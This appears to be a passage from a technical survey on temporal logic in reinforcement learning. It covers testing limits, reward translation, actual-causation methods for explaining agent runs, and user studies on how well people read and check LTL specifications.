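Suppose a robot must never drop a glass and can use either of two grippers. One never drops anything, and the other drops the glass once in a million steps on average. If the robot runs forever, the second gripper is certain to break the rule. But in a trial of 1,000 steps, there is a 99.9% chance that the two look identical. A longer trial would help in this case, but however long the trial, a gripper could fail too rarely for it to detect.

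A deadline removes the difficulty. If the rule only has to hold for 1,000 steps, the worse gripper breaks it 0.1% of the time, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. The limit therefore does not apply to rules such as "no dropped glass in the next 1,000 steps" or tasks such as "reach the goal within 50 steps". It does apply to LTLf formulas unless the designer caps the length of a run, because "always" and "eventually" have no deadline, even though each run is finite.

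The convergence theorems for ACQL and for the methods of Corazza and colleagues are consistent with this result, because they apply in the limit of infinite training and don't bound the number of steps needed.

Knowledge about the environment can also help. If an engineer knows that any gripper capable of dropping a glass does so at least once in 1,000 steps, then 5,000 steps without a drop are strong evidence that a gripper is safe. A causal fact could rule out a failure entirely, which no finite trial could do. For example, if a gripper's lock makes it impossible to open while it holds something, it will never drop a glass by opening.

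A separate problem is that translating a formula into rewards can change which behaviour ranks best. Suppose one route through a building always reaches the goal in 100 steps, and another reaches it in five steps but fails 10% of the time. The reliable route is more likely to satisfy the formula "eventually goal". But with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, the reliable route is worth 0.37 and the risky one 0.86. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 puts the reliable route ahead, 0.905 to 0.896. In a building where the reliable route takes 200 steps and the risky one still takes five, the risky route is again worth more, 0.896 to 0.819. For any fixed discount factor below 1, there is some building where the risky route is worth more. Alur and colleagues proved more generally that certain kinds of translation from temporal logic to rewards cannot exist.

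### Readable memory and unread preferences

Adalat and Belardinelli suggest that rewards defined in temporal logic improve "interpretability and maintainability", and many papers in this field make similar claims. An explicit formula shows what the designer asked for, and its automaton shows what the agent can remember, but neither shows what the agent has learned to do.

The hospital robot makes the difference visible. Suppose it learns from rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9. It earns 1 for reaching the ward clean and slightly less for reaching it dirty, because the designer subtracts a penalty. In the hall, with the automaton in "dirty", the finished table contains these values:

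| Penalty for entering dirty | Value of heading for the station | Value of entering the ward | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Enters the ward dirty every time |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.50 | Heads for the station |

Both robots have the same three-state automaton, but one of them breaks the rule in every run. A nurse who read the automaton would see that each robot keeps track of whether it is clean, and might reasonably assume that both follow the rule. The nurse couldn't predict the violations from the size of the penalty alone, because a robot's choice also depends on the discount factor, the sprayer and the distance to the station. Similarly, the traffic agents of Corazza and colleagues caused congestion during training despite having a correct automaton.

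In ACQL, the preferences are harder to inspect. An engineer can look up the current goals and the safety condition for each automaton state, but the agent's choices come from its two neural networks. If the safety network predicts a margin of 0.1 when the true margin is −0.1, the agent may enter the forbidden region even though the automaton's safety condition is correct.

A readable memory does support one kind of prediction. If a policy uses only the robot's location and the automaton state, it must choose actions the same way whenever those two are the same, whatever happened earlier. A technician can tell from the careful robot's automaton that the robot will return to a broken sprayer the fiftieth time just as it did the first, because its memory doesn't count failures.

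A model checker can analyze the preferences even when the table is too large for anyone to read. It looks up the chosen action in each situation the robot can reach, then solves the equations. The resulting violation probability is 100% for the robot with the small penalty and 12.2% for the other.

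## Explaining one run through temporal counterfactuals

Model checking can show that a careful hospital robot breaks its rule in 12.2% of runs. When a robot has just entered the ward dirty, hospital staff also want to know why that run went wrong. This is a question of actual causation, or what caused one particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts it with general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer". An arrow in a causal diagram is also a general statement, because it covers every run.

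### When an event counts as a cause

Lawyers use the but-for test, in which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern uses a standard example to show how it fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so by this test Suzy's throw isn't a cause.

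Halpern's definition works on a model with a variable for each event and an equation for how each event depends on the others. Here, Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit first. A cause must meet three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
2. Some change to the cause would have prevented the effect, possibly while we hold certain other variables at the values they actually had.
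3. No smaller part of the cause meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw never saves the bottle, because Suzy's rock still hits it.

The third condition removes irrelevant details. Dropping a lit cigarette may cause a fire, but "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause. The condition can also make two events a single joint cause. If lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a forest, and either would have burned it down, the forest would still have burned without one of them, so the two together are the cause.

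Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual causation is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) considers twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest.

### Causes that are spread over time

We could apply this definition to a run by using one variable for each action at each step. A cause would then be a list such as "pressed the button at step 1 and step 3". *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) treats both causes and effects as temporal properties, so a cause can be a more general pattern such as "keeps pressing the button".

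In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) summarise the conditions for causality, which closely follow Halpern's. The observed run must have both the cause property and the effect property. The most similar runs without the cause must also lack the effect. No narrower property may meet these two conditions.

The idea of the "most similar" alternative comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In his theory, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true, roughly, if B holds in the possible worlds that have A and otherwise differ least from ours. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, replace worlds with runs. One run is closer to the original than another if it has only some of the other's changes. For example, a run changed only at step 1 is closer than a run changed at steps 1 and 2. But a run changed only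 at step 1 and a run changed only at step 2 can't be ranked or called equally close, whereas Lewis assumed that any two worlds can be compared.

The paper's example is an elevator in a three-storey building that moves between the bottom and middle floors forever. The statement to evaluate is "If the elevator had at some point gone up twice in a row, it would have been at the top two steps after the start." This holds if we change its second move from down to up, but if we change its fourth move instead, it reaches the top after four steps. Neither changed run is closer to the original than the other. Lewis's formula for "would" requires the result to hold in only one direction of change, so it makes the statement true, even though the answer depends on which move we change.

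Finkbeiner and Siber therefore add two operators. "Universal would" requires the result to hold in the closest runs in every direction, and "existential might" requires it in at least one. These operators and Lewis's original "would" and "might" also have minimal versions, which make the "if" part as broad as possible so that it requires no unnecessary changes.

An endless run may have no closest alternative. Suppose we ask what would have happened if the elevator had eventually gone down for good. A run where this happens from step 12 is closer to the original than one where it happens from step 10, and a later step always gives a closer run. According to Finkbeiner and Siber, Coenen and colleagues avoid this problem by using a coarser measure of similarity, which treats very different runs as equally close. Finkbeiner and Siber keep the finer measure and check what happens from some point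 onwards as the runs get closer. Episodes with a fixed time limit and a finite choice of actions always have closest alternatives, but there may be several that are not comparable in closeness.

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can always determine whether such a statement is true of a run that ends in a repeating loop, given suitable formulas that define which runs are possible and how similar they are. A finite episode fits this form if we add an empty step at the end that repeats forever. They name the runs of reinforcement-learning agents as an application but don't test their logic on any such runs.

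### Why did the dog get out?

Suppose a household robot has three possible actions. It can press a button that toggles the garden gate between open and shut, open the kitchen door, which then stays open, or wait. The dog runs off as soon as the gate and the door are both open. One afternoon, the robot does the following.

| Step | Action | Gate afterwards | Kitchen door afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
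| 1 | Presses the button | Open | Shut |
| 2 | Opens the door | Open | Open, and the dog runs off |
| 3 | Presses the button | Shut | Open |
| 4 | Waits | Shut | Open |

The effect is F(gate ∧ door), which means that the gate and the door are eventually open at the same time. We find the but-for causes by changing the robot's actions and keeping the others as they were.

| Change | Result | Does the dog run off? |
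|---|---|---|
| Wait at step 1 | The press at step 3 now opens the gate | Yes, at step 3 |
| Wait at step 2 | The door stays shut | No |
| Wait at step 3 | The dog has already gone | Yes, at step 2 |
| Press at step 4 | The dog has already gone | Yes, at step 2 |
| Wait at steps 1 and 3 | The gate stays shut | No |

Opening the door is a but-for cause by itself, and the two presses are a joint cause. The second press actually shut the gate. It is part of the joint cause only because it would have opened the gate if the first press hadn't.

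Halpern's definition handles this as it handles Billy's rock. In the actual run, the gate was shut after step 3. If we hold that fixed and have the robot wait at step 1, the gate is never open and the dog stays. The first press is therefore a cause without the second, and so is opening the door.

We can also write the cause as a temporal property. If we compare runs by their actions and hold nothing else fixed, it is

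X open ∧ (press ∨ XX press)

This means that the robot opens the door at step 2 and presses the button at step 1 or step 3. The formula includes a press after the dog has gone because the effect only requires the dog to run off at some point. If we narrow the effect to "the dog runs off at step 2", waiting at step 1 is enough to prevent it, and the cause becomes press ∧ X open. More generally, Carelli and colleagues report that if "next" is the only temporal operator in the effect and occurs n times, the cause never needs more than n "next" operators, so it doesn't have to refer to anything later than the effect.

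### How the closest run changes the answer

The dog's owner might ask whether the dog would have stayed if the gate had been shut at the end of step 2. If we compare runs by the robot's actions, a single change is enough, and there are two places to make it:

- The robot doesn't press the button at step 1. It opens the door at step 2 and then the gate at step 3, so the dog runs off.
- The robot presses the button at step 2 instead of opening the door. The door never opens, so the dog stays.

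Neither change is closer to the original than the other. Under Lewis's operators, it is true that the dog would have stayed but false that it might have, which makes no sense. Under Finkbeiner and Siber's operators, the dog might have stayed, but it isn't true that it would have.

Now suppose we compare runs by the positions of the gate and the door. If the robot waits at step 1 but still presses at step 3, the gate's position differs from the actual run at all four steps. Two other runs are tied for closest. In one, the robot waits at both steps 1 and 3, and only the gate differs, at the first two steps. In the other, the robot's actions are press, press, open, wait, and the gate and the door each differ only at step 2. The dog stays in both of these runs, so the answer is now that it would have stayed.

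Both ways of comparing runs are valid. If the owner wants to know what the robot should have done differently, comparing actions makes sense. Comparing positions is more natural for asking whether a shut gate would have kept the dog in.

Neither comparison accounts for the robot's policy. The robot may have pressed the button at step 3 because it saw that the gate was open. If the gate had been shut, the robot might not have pressed the button, and repeating the press would then give a run that this policy would never produce. To avoid this, we could change step 1 and let the policy choose the remaining actions, much as PCFTL lets a new policy take over part of a run. If the robot still opened the door but left the gate shut, the dog would stay, and the first press would be a but-for cause by itself.

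### What the tools can handle

With four actions, we can test everything by hand. For larger systems, *Checking and Sketching Causes on Temporal Sequences* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues) presents CATS, the first tool that automatically checks whether a given temporal property is a cause. CATS can also complete a partly written formula by trying every possibility. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to construct the cause as an automaton without starting from a candidate.

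Carelli and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the size of such automata grows exponentially with the size of the system and doubly exponentially with the size of the effect's description. For example, the doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) is 256 when n is 3 and more than four billion when n is 5. A cause that large would be correct, but a person could not use it as an explanation.

*Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) looks for lists of events that explain a violation in systems where exact timing matters. MITL is a temporal logic with time windows, like STL, but for named events. In the paper's example, two machines each have a critical stage that lasts exactly three time units, and they must never be in it together. The first machine enters it after one time unit and the second after two, so they overlap and break the rule. The tool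 finds four actual causes: each machine's waiting time and each machine's entry into the stage.

A waiting time can be any number, so there are infinitely many alternatives to test. The tool builds an automaton that covers all of them and has a model checker search it for a run without the violation. The tool also doesn't have to test every set of events. Once it finds that changing a set can't prevent the violation, it can skip all subsets of that set, and once it finds a set that can, it can skip any larger set containing it because the extra events are unnecessary.

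In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) apply actual causation to systems with chance events, including two trained agents. One agent drives a car up a hill in the Mountain Car simulation, and the other lands a spacecraft in Lunar Lander. They also test a simulated F-16 fighter jet whose autopilot isn't a learned policy. Here, a cause is a state that makes failure more likely than in comparable runs that avoid that state.

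In a small Mountain Car example, the car has a 50% chance of entering a slow state, from which it fails 69% of the time. Otherwise it enters a faster state, from which it fails 30% of the time. The probability of entering the slow state and then failing is therefore 34.5%, compared with 15% for the faster state, so the slow state is the cause.

The paper's general formula is less strict than this example. It replaces the 34.5% with the probability of reaching the slow state while failure is still possible, which is 50%. If the slow state led to failure only 1% of the time, the formula would still compare 50% with 15% and count the slow state as the cause.

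The table below shows how long the two tools took. For the machines and Fischer's protocol, a standard test in which several processes share a resource, the times are for finding all actual causes. For the simulations, the times are for finding one cause with the faster version of a method that first groups similar states.

| System | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two machines | 11 events | 5 seconds |
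| Four machines | 19 events | 5.5 minutes |
| Fischer's protocol, two processes | 12 events | 10 seconds |
| Fischer's protocol, four processes | 20 events | 26 minutes |
| Mountain Car | 27,547 states | 1 second |
| Lunar Lander | 47,915 states | 10 seconds |
| F-16 reaching a target speed | 13,842 states | 6.6 minutes |

Without grouping, the F-16 search took two hours and 40 minutes.

For lists of events, the length of the run is the main obstacle to searching for causes. Twenty events have about a million subsets, and each extra event doubles the number. The gene-therapy episodes of Corazza and colleagues have up to 100 actions, which gives about 10³⁰ subsets. Searching only for small causes would still be practical, because 100 actions have only 4,950 pairs. Such a search might often be enough, since the actual causes in the timed experiments contained no more than two events on average.

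### The policy behind the action

The Lunar Lander result shows that an explanation may reveal little about a learned policy. Rafieioskouei and colleagues trace one failed landing to a state in which the lander is too far to the side, is sinking, and fires its main engine. This doesn't show that firing the engine was a mistake. To test that, we would need to keep the position and speed the same and change only the action. Their model doesn't allow this comparison because they built it by running the trained agent, so it contains only the actions that the agent chose.

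The original simulations have no randomness, so Rafieioskouei and colleagues created the alternatives by adding random disturbances and drew their probabilities at random. The causes they found therefore apply to the noisy model, and might be different for a lander in real wind.

Any counterfactual explanation depends on a model of what could have happened. Finkbeiner and Siber describe the possible runs of their elevator with a temporal-logic formula, and a designer could try using a causal diagram instead. But if the diagram includes the barometer arrow, there is a storm in every alternative run where a child pushes the needle down, so the explanation would wrongly identify the push as the cause of the storm.

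Even with a perfect model, the causes of one run don't reliably apply to the next. If the dog's owner forbade the robot to open the kitchen door at step 2, the robot could still open the door at step 1 and the gate at step 2, with the same result. The rule G ¬(gate ∧ door) forbids both runs, and a model checker can calculate how often the policy breaks it.

The causes also don't explain why the robot opened the door while the gate was open. Its policy may not receive the gate's position as an input, in which case the robot needs a sensor. If the policy does receive the position, the rewards may still favour opening the door, as with the hospital robot and its small penalty, and the designer has to change them. Or the robot may have met this situation too rarely in training to learn what happens. Any of these problems could produce the same four steps, and the analysis would then give the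 same causes.

To tell them apart, an engineer has to examine the policy. If the robot uses a Q-table, the engineer can check whether it has separate entries for an open and a shut gate, and how often training updated them.

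## Whether people can read and check the formulas

A cause formula or a learned automaton helps an engineer only if the engineer can read it and draw the right conclusions from it. That takes several abilities, which the hospital robot's rule, ¬ward W clean, can illustrate:

- Paraphrasing the formula means putting it into words. The robot doesn't enter the ward before it has disinfected itself.
- Predicting the agent means knowing what the robot will do. The formula doesn't settle this, since a robot trained with too small a penalty enters the ward dirty every time.
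- Noticing that the specification is wrong means finding behaviour that the formula allows and the hospital doesn't want. For example, the robot could disinfect itself at eight, take out the rubbish at nine and enter the ward at ten. This satisfies the rule, because the robot only has to disinfect itself once.

A nurse could paraphrase the rule perfectly and never think of the rubbish.

Researchers who call formulas interpretable seldom test any of these abilities. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) identifies 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claim temporal logic is interpretable. Three cited social-science research to support the claim, and none tested it on people.

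None of the temporal-causal learning experiments by Partovi Aria and Xu, Paliwal and colleagues, Corazza and colleagues, or Baharisangari and colleagues had people read the formulas, so the evidence has to come from studies of other formulas and other explanations.

### Putting formulas into words

The project behind *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to linear temporal logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

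Students on a logic course and researchers who already knew the logic were given short formulas, mostly about a panel of red, green and blue lights. In the main survey of 57 students, 23% of their English descriptions of formulas were wrong, as were 47% of the formulas they wrote for English sentences. For 29 researchers, the figures were 15% and 28%.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, included LTLf, the logic used in the causal diagrams. Participants also had to judge whether a given run satisfies a given formula. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

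| Participants | Matching a run to a formula | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on a course about self-programming agents, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students on an embedded-systems course, before a lecture on the logic | 27% | 48% | 66% |
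| 24 students on the embedded-systems course, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so only large differences between rows are informative. The researchers may have done worse than the students on the agents course because those students had recently had lectures and homework on the subject, while many of the researchers answered in a 15-minute slot at the symposium. On the embedded-systems course, errors fell slightly after the lecture even though the second test was harder.

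In every group, matching was easiest and writing was hardest. People with some training can therefore usually paraphrase a short formula, but designers who write causal diagrams by hand are doing the task that people most often get wrong.

### Common misreadings

Some mistakes kept coming back in both studies.

| Formula | Mistaken reading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| red U green | Red stays on until green comes on, which may never happen | Red stays on until green comes on, and green does come on |
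| red U green | Red goes off when green comes on | Red may stay on after that |
| red → XXX red | Whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later | If red is on at the first step, it is on at the fourth |
| red → XXX red | If red is on, it stays on for the next three steps | The formula doesn't restrict the two steps in between |
| F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | Red is on exactly once | Red comes on at least once and later goes off for good |

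Half of the 57 students in the 2022 survey overlooked that "until" requires the second event to happen, and so did nine of the 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), the slides for a talk on teaching this logic, sets out two readings of "x until y", which differ in whether x has to stop when y begins. In ordinary English, "the baby sleeps until the phone rings" suggests that the phone wakes the baby, but in temporal logic the baby may keep sleeping.

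The last formula in the table could cause harm in a medical task. A doctor who wants an agent to give exactly one dose might write F(dose ∧ X G ¬dose), but an agent that gives five doses and then stops also satisfies this formula. Fourteen people in the later study, including some from the research symposium, made the same mistake with the red light.

The most common mistake people made when writing formulas in 2022 was leaving out an "always" (G). Without its G, the soda rule is soda → (¬office W pot), which applies only if the agent has the soda at the very first step. Nearly every run would satisfy it, so the agent would gain nothing from the designer's knowledge. Causal diagrams prevent this mistake because the translation adds a G to every arrow, but the designer still has to get every operator right in the formulas at either end of an arrow.

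### A blinking light that can never come on

One formula from the later study shows how convincing a wrong reading can be:

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

The formula seems to mean that whenever the red light is on, it goes off at the next step and comes back on at the step after, so the light blinks. This reading is correct for runs that never end. In LTLf, however, every run ends, so if the light ever comes on, there is a last step at which it is on. The formula requires the light to be on again two steps later, which is a contradiction. Only runs in which the light never comes on satisfy the formula, so it is equivalent to G ¬red.

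Seven descriptions, including one from the symposium, missed this. One respondent gave the blinking reading and added that the run must have at least three steps.

Suppose a designer uses the formula in a causal diagram to describe a blinking warning light. When the light first comes on, the causal automaton enters a rejecting state and can never return to an accepting one. The algorithm of Paliwal and colleagues then ends the episode with a reward of 0. If the agent has to pass the light to reach its goal, it never earns a reward, and the designer may spend a long time searching the learning algorithm for the fault.

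A weaker version of "next" fixes this because it counts as true when the run is over. If it replaces both X's, the formula allows the light to blink until the run ends.

### Spotting a bad specification

Besides reading each formula correctly, someone checking a robot's specification has to consider every behaviour it allows. Siu and colleagues tested whether people can do this.

Their 62 participants included 13 who said they were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red players. A specification in signal temporal logic limited the plans that the blue team could follow, and participants had to choose between three answers:

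- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- Some plan that meets the specification loses.
- No plan can meet the specification.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Every permitted plan won in half of the cases in the pool, so someone who always answered that every permitted plan wins would have scored about 50%.

Participants made most of their mistakes on specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. They misjudged these more often than not, but were usually right about the good ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, this is the more dangerous error because it leads people to approve specifications that permit harm.

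Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain their mistakes. The study didn't include automata, so it doesn't show how well people would check the ones TCIRL learns.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A company that asked its most experienced engineer to approve a specification therefore couldn't use that engineer's confidence to judge whether the approval was correct. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier research on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accurate interpretation better than the type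 of training did.

### Drawing example runs

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested a method from education in which participants work with the material instead of only looking at it. In a simpler game, a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid.

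One group just answered "valid" or "invalid". The other two had to draw runs on the grid first. They needed three runs that met the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that met it and lost before they could answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program checked whether each run met the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
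| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the groups were small, at about 15 people each after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who had given up. The five-point gap between the first and last groups has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so drawing could still have a useful effect that this study was too small to detect.

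Overall accuracy was 65%, which is what someone would score by knowing three answers in ten and guessing the rest. This is not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier study, because guessing alone gives 50% with the two options here and 33% with the three options there. Hurley and colleagues conclude that accuracy at this level would be unacceptable for most real uses. As in the earlier study, participants' confidence did not reliably predict who was right.

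The drawings suggest why the exercise helped so little. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn runs that met it. They understood the formula well enough to draw runs it permits, but a few examples of winning runs can't rule out losing ones. In the hospital example, a nurse could draw three runs in which the robot disinfects itself and goes straight to the ward, without drawing any that involve the rubbish.

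One participant had a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. The imaginary opponent in a shield's safety game has the same role. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a computer could find edge cases and show them to people. In signal temporal logic, these might be runs with robustness just above zero.

### Predicting an agent from causal explanations

The best evidence that causal content helps people comes from a different kind of explanation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested 120 people on an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II.

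Participants watched five short clips of the agent. Those in the explanation groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. Half of these clips showed behaviour that an earlier explanation covered directly. The other half required participants to combine several explanations.

The study had four groups of 30 people. The first received causal explanations, which followed a chain from the action to the agent's goal. For example, one explanation was that the agent builds supply depots to have more of them, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The second group received a more detailed version that broke actions down into smaller ones. The third was told only which variable an action was likely to increase, and the fourth saw the clips without any explanation.

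| Explanation | Score out of 16 | Share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variable only | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

The score gives two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", so always answering "I don't know" would score 8. The shares come from a second analysis by Madumal and colleagues that gives no points for "I don't know". Causal explanations led to about one more correct prediction out of eight than no explanation, a statistically significant difference. The more detailed version did not differ significantly from no explanation.

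Participants who received the causal explanations didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher than the others did or trust the agent significantly more. Researchers who relied only on people's own ratings of their understanding could therefore have missed the improvement.

The causal explanations mentioned the agent's goal, whereas the "relevant variable" explanations only linked an action to a variable, so some of the gain may come from knowing the goal rather than from following the causal chain. The agent's world was small, with four actions and nine variables, and the designers had to supply the direction of every causal link.

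None of these explanations used temporal logic. Madumal and colleagues used structural causal models, which consist of equations like those in Pearl's model of the firing squad. Participants saw the result as a sentence and a small graph. The experiment supports the claim that causal information can help people predict what an agent will do, but it did not test whether they could get this information from an LTLf formula.

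A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), identifies another limitation. The equations describe the environment, so the explanations show why an action would be good, which may not be why the agent chose it. The two reasons are often the same for an agent that plays sensibly, but not for the hospital robot with the small penalty.

In the follow-up, 30 people also explained an agent's behaviour in their own words. References to time, such as what the agent would do later, were the third most common element in their 240 explanations. One person explained that the agent wants barracks so that it can then train soldiers. People evidently find it natural to explain behaviour through the order of events, which temporal logic also describes. But the participants wrote in English and weren't asked to read a formula.

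### Judging runs instead of formulas

If people struggle to check formulas, a program could show them runs and work out the formula from their answers. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people taught a robot to set a table, 15 in person and 12 remotely. The robot never set the table incorrectly in the tests afterwards. Its final belief about the task was similar but not identical to the true formula, with a median similarity of 0.83. A robot can therefore pass its tests with a slightly wrong formula, and the error might matter only in situations the tests didn't include.

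Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, choose the runs more systematically. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It asks a teacher to label a few runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. It lists all LTLf formulas up to a certain size that agree with these labels, and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival formula from the list and looks for a run on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent and it drops the rival.
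4. It asks the teacher to label the run, removes every formula that disagrees with the answer, and repeats the comparison with the formulas that remain.

For example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The algorithm's hypothesis might require only that every pickup has some later delivery, with the correct formula as a rival. The run {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} separates the two because it satisfies the hypothesis but violates the correct formula. The teacher can see that the robot picked up a second object too soon without knowing any logic.

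The teacher can also give hints by answering the algorithm's plain-language questions, such as whether something required is missing. If the teacher answers that every pickup needs a delivery, the algorithm can try formulas with this property first. In this example, the hint reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

In the experiments, a program answered all the queries by evaluating the true formula on each run, so it never made a mistake. It also supplied the hints, which Roy and Huang assumed had already been translated correctly into formulas. Under these conditions, the algorithm identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every rival. When any sequence of events was possible, it needed about six labels on average after the first ten. Its initial limit on formula size was only one above the true size, which a real user wouldn't know.

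Human mistakes could matter a lot, because a single wrong label permanently removes the true formula from the list. If a person mislabels one run in twenty, independently each time, the chance of getting all 16 labels right is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. The error rate could be higher than on ordinary runs, since the algorithm picks runs on which two plausible formulas disagree. To use the method with people, designers would probably need to repeat some questions or let the algorithm tolerate a few contradictions.

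Even so, the questions address the weakness found in the capture-the-flag experiments, where participants tended to miss the losing run. This algorithm searches for informative runs itself, so the person only has to judge them. For the hospital robot, one question might be whether it may disinfect itself, take out the rubbish and then enter the ward. A nurse might never have thought of this run but could reject it immediately.

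Using the same method for a causal diagram would require the teacher to know whether a run can happen at all. For a task or a safety rule, the teacher only has to know whether a run is acceptable, and the user is the authority on that. The farmer knows that buying a tree after selling the seed would be welcome, but may be wrong to think that no affordable tree will ever come up for sale.
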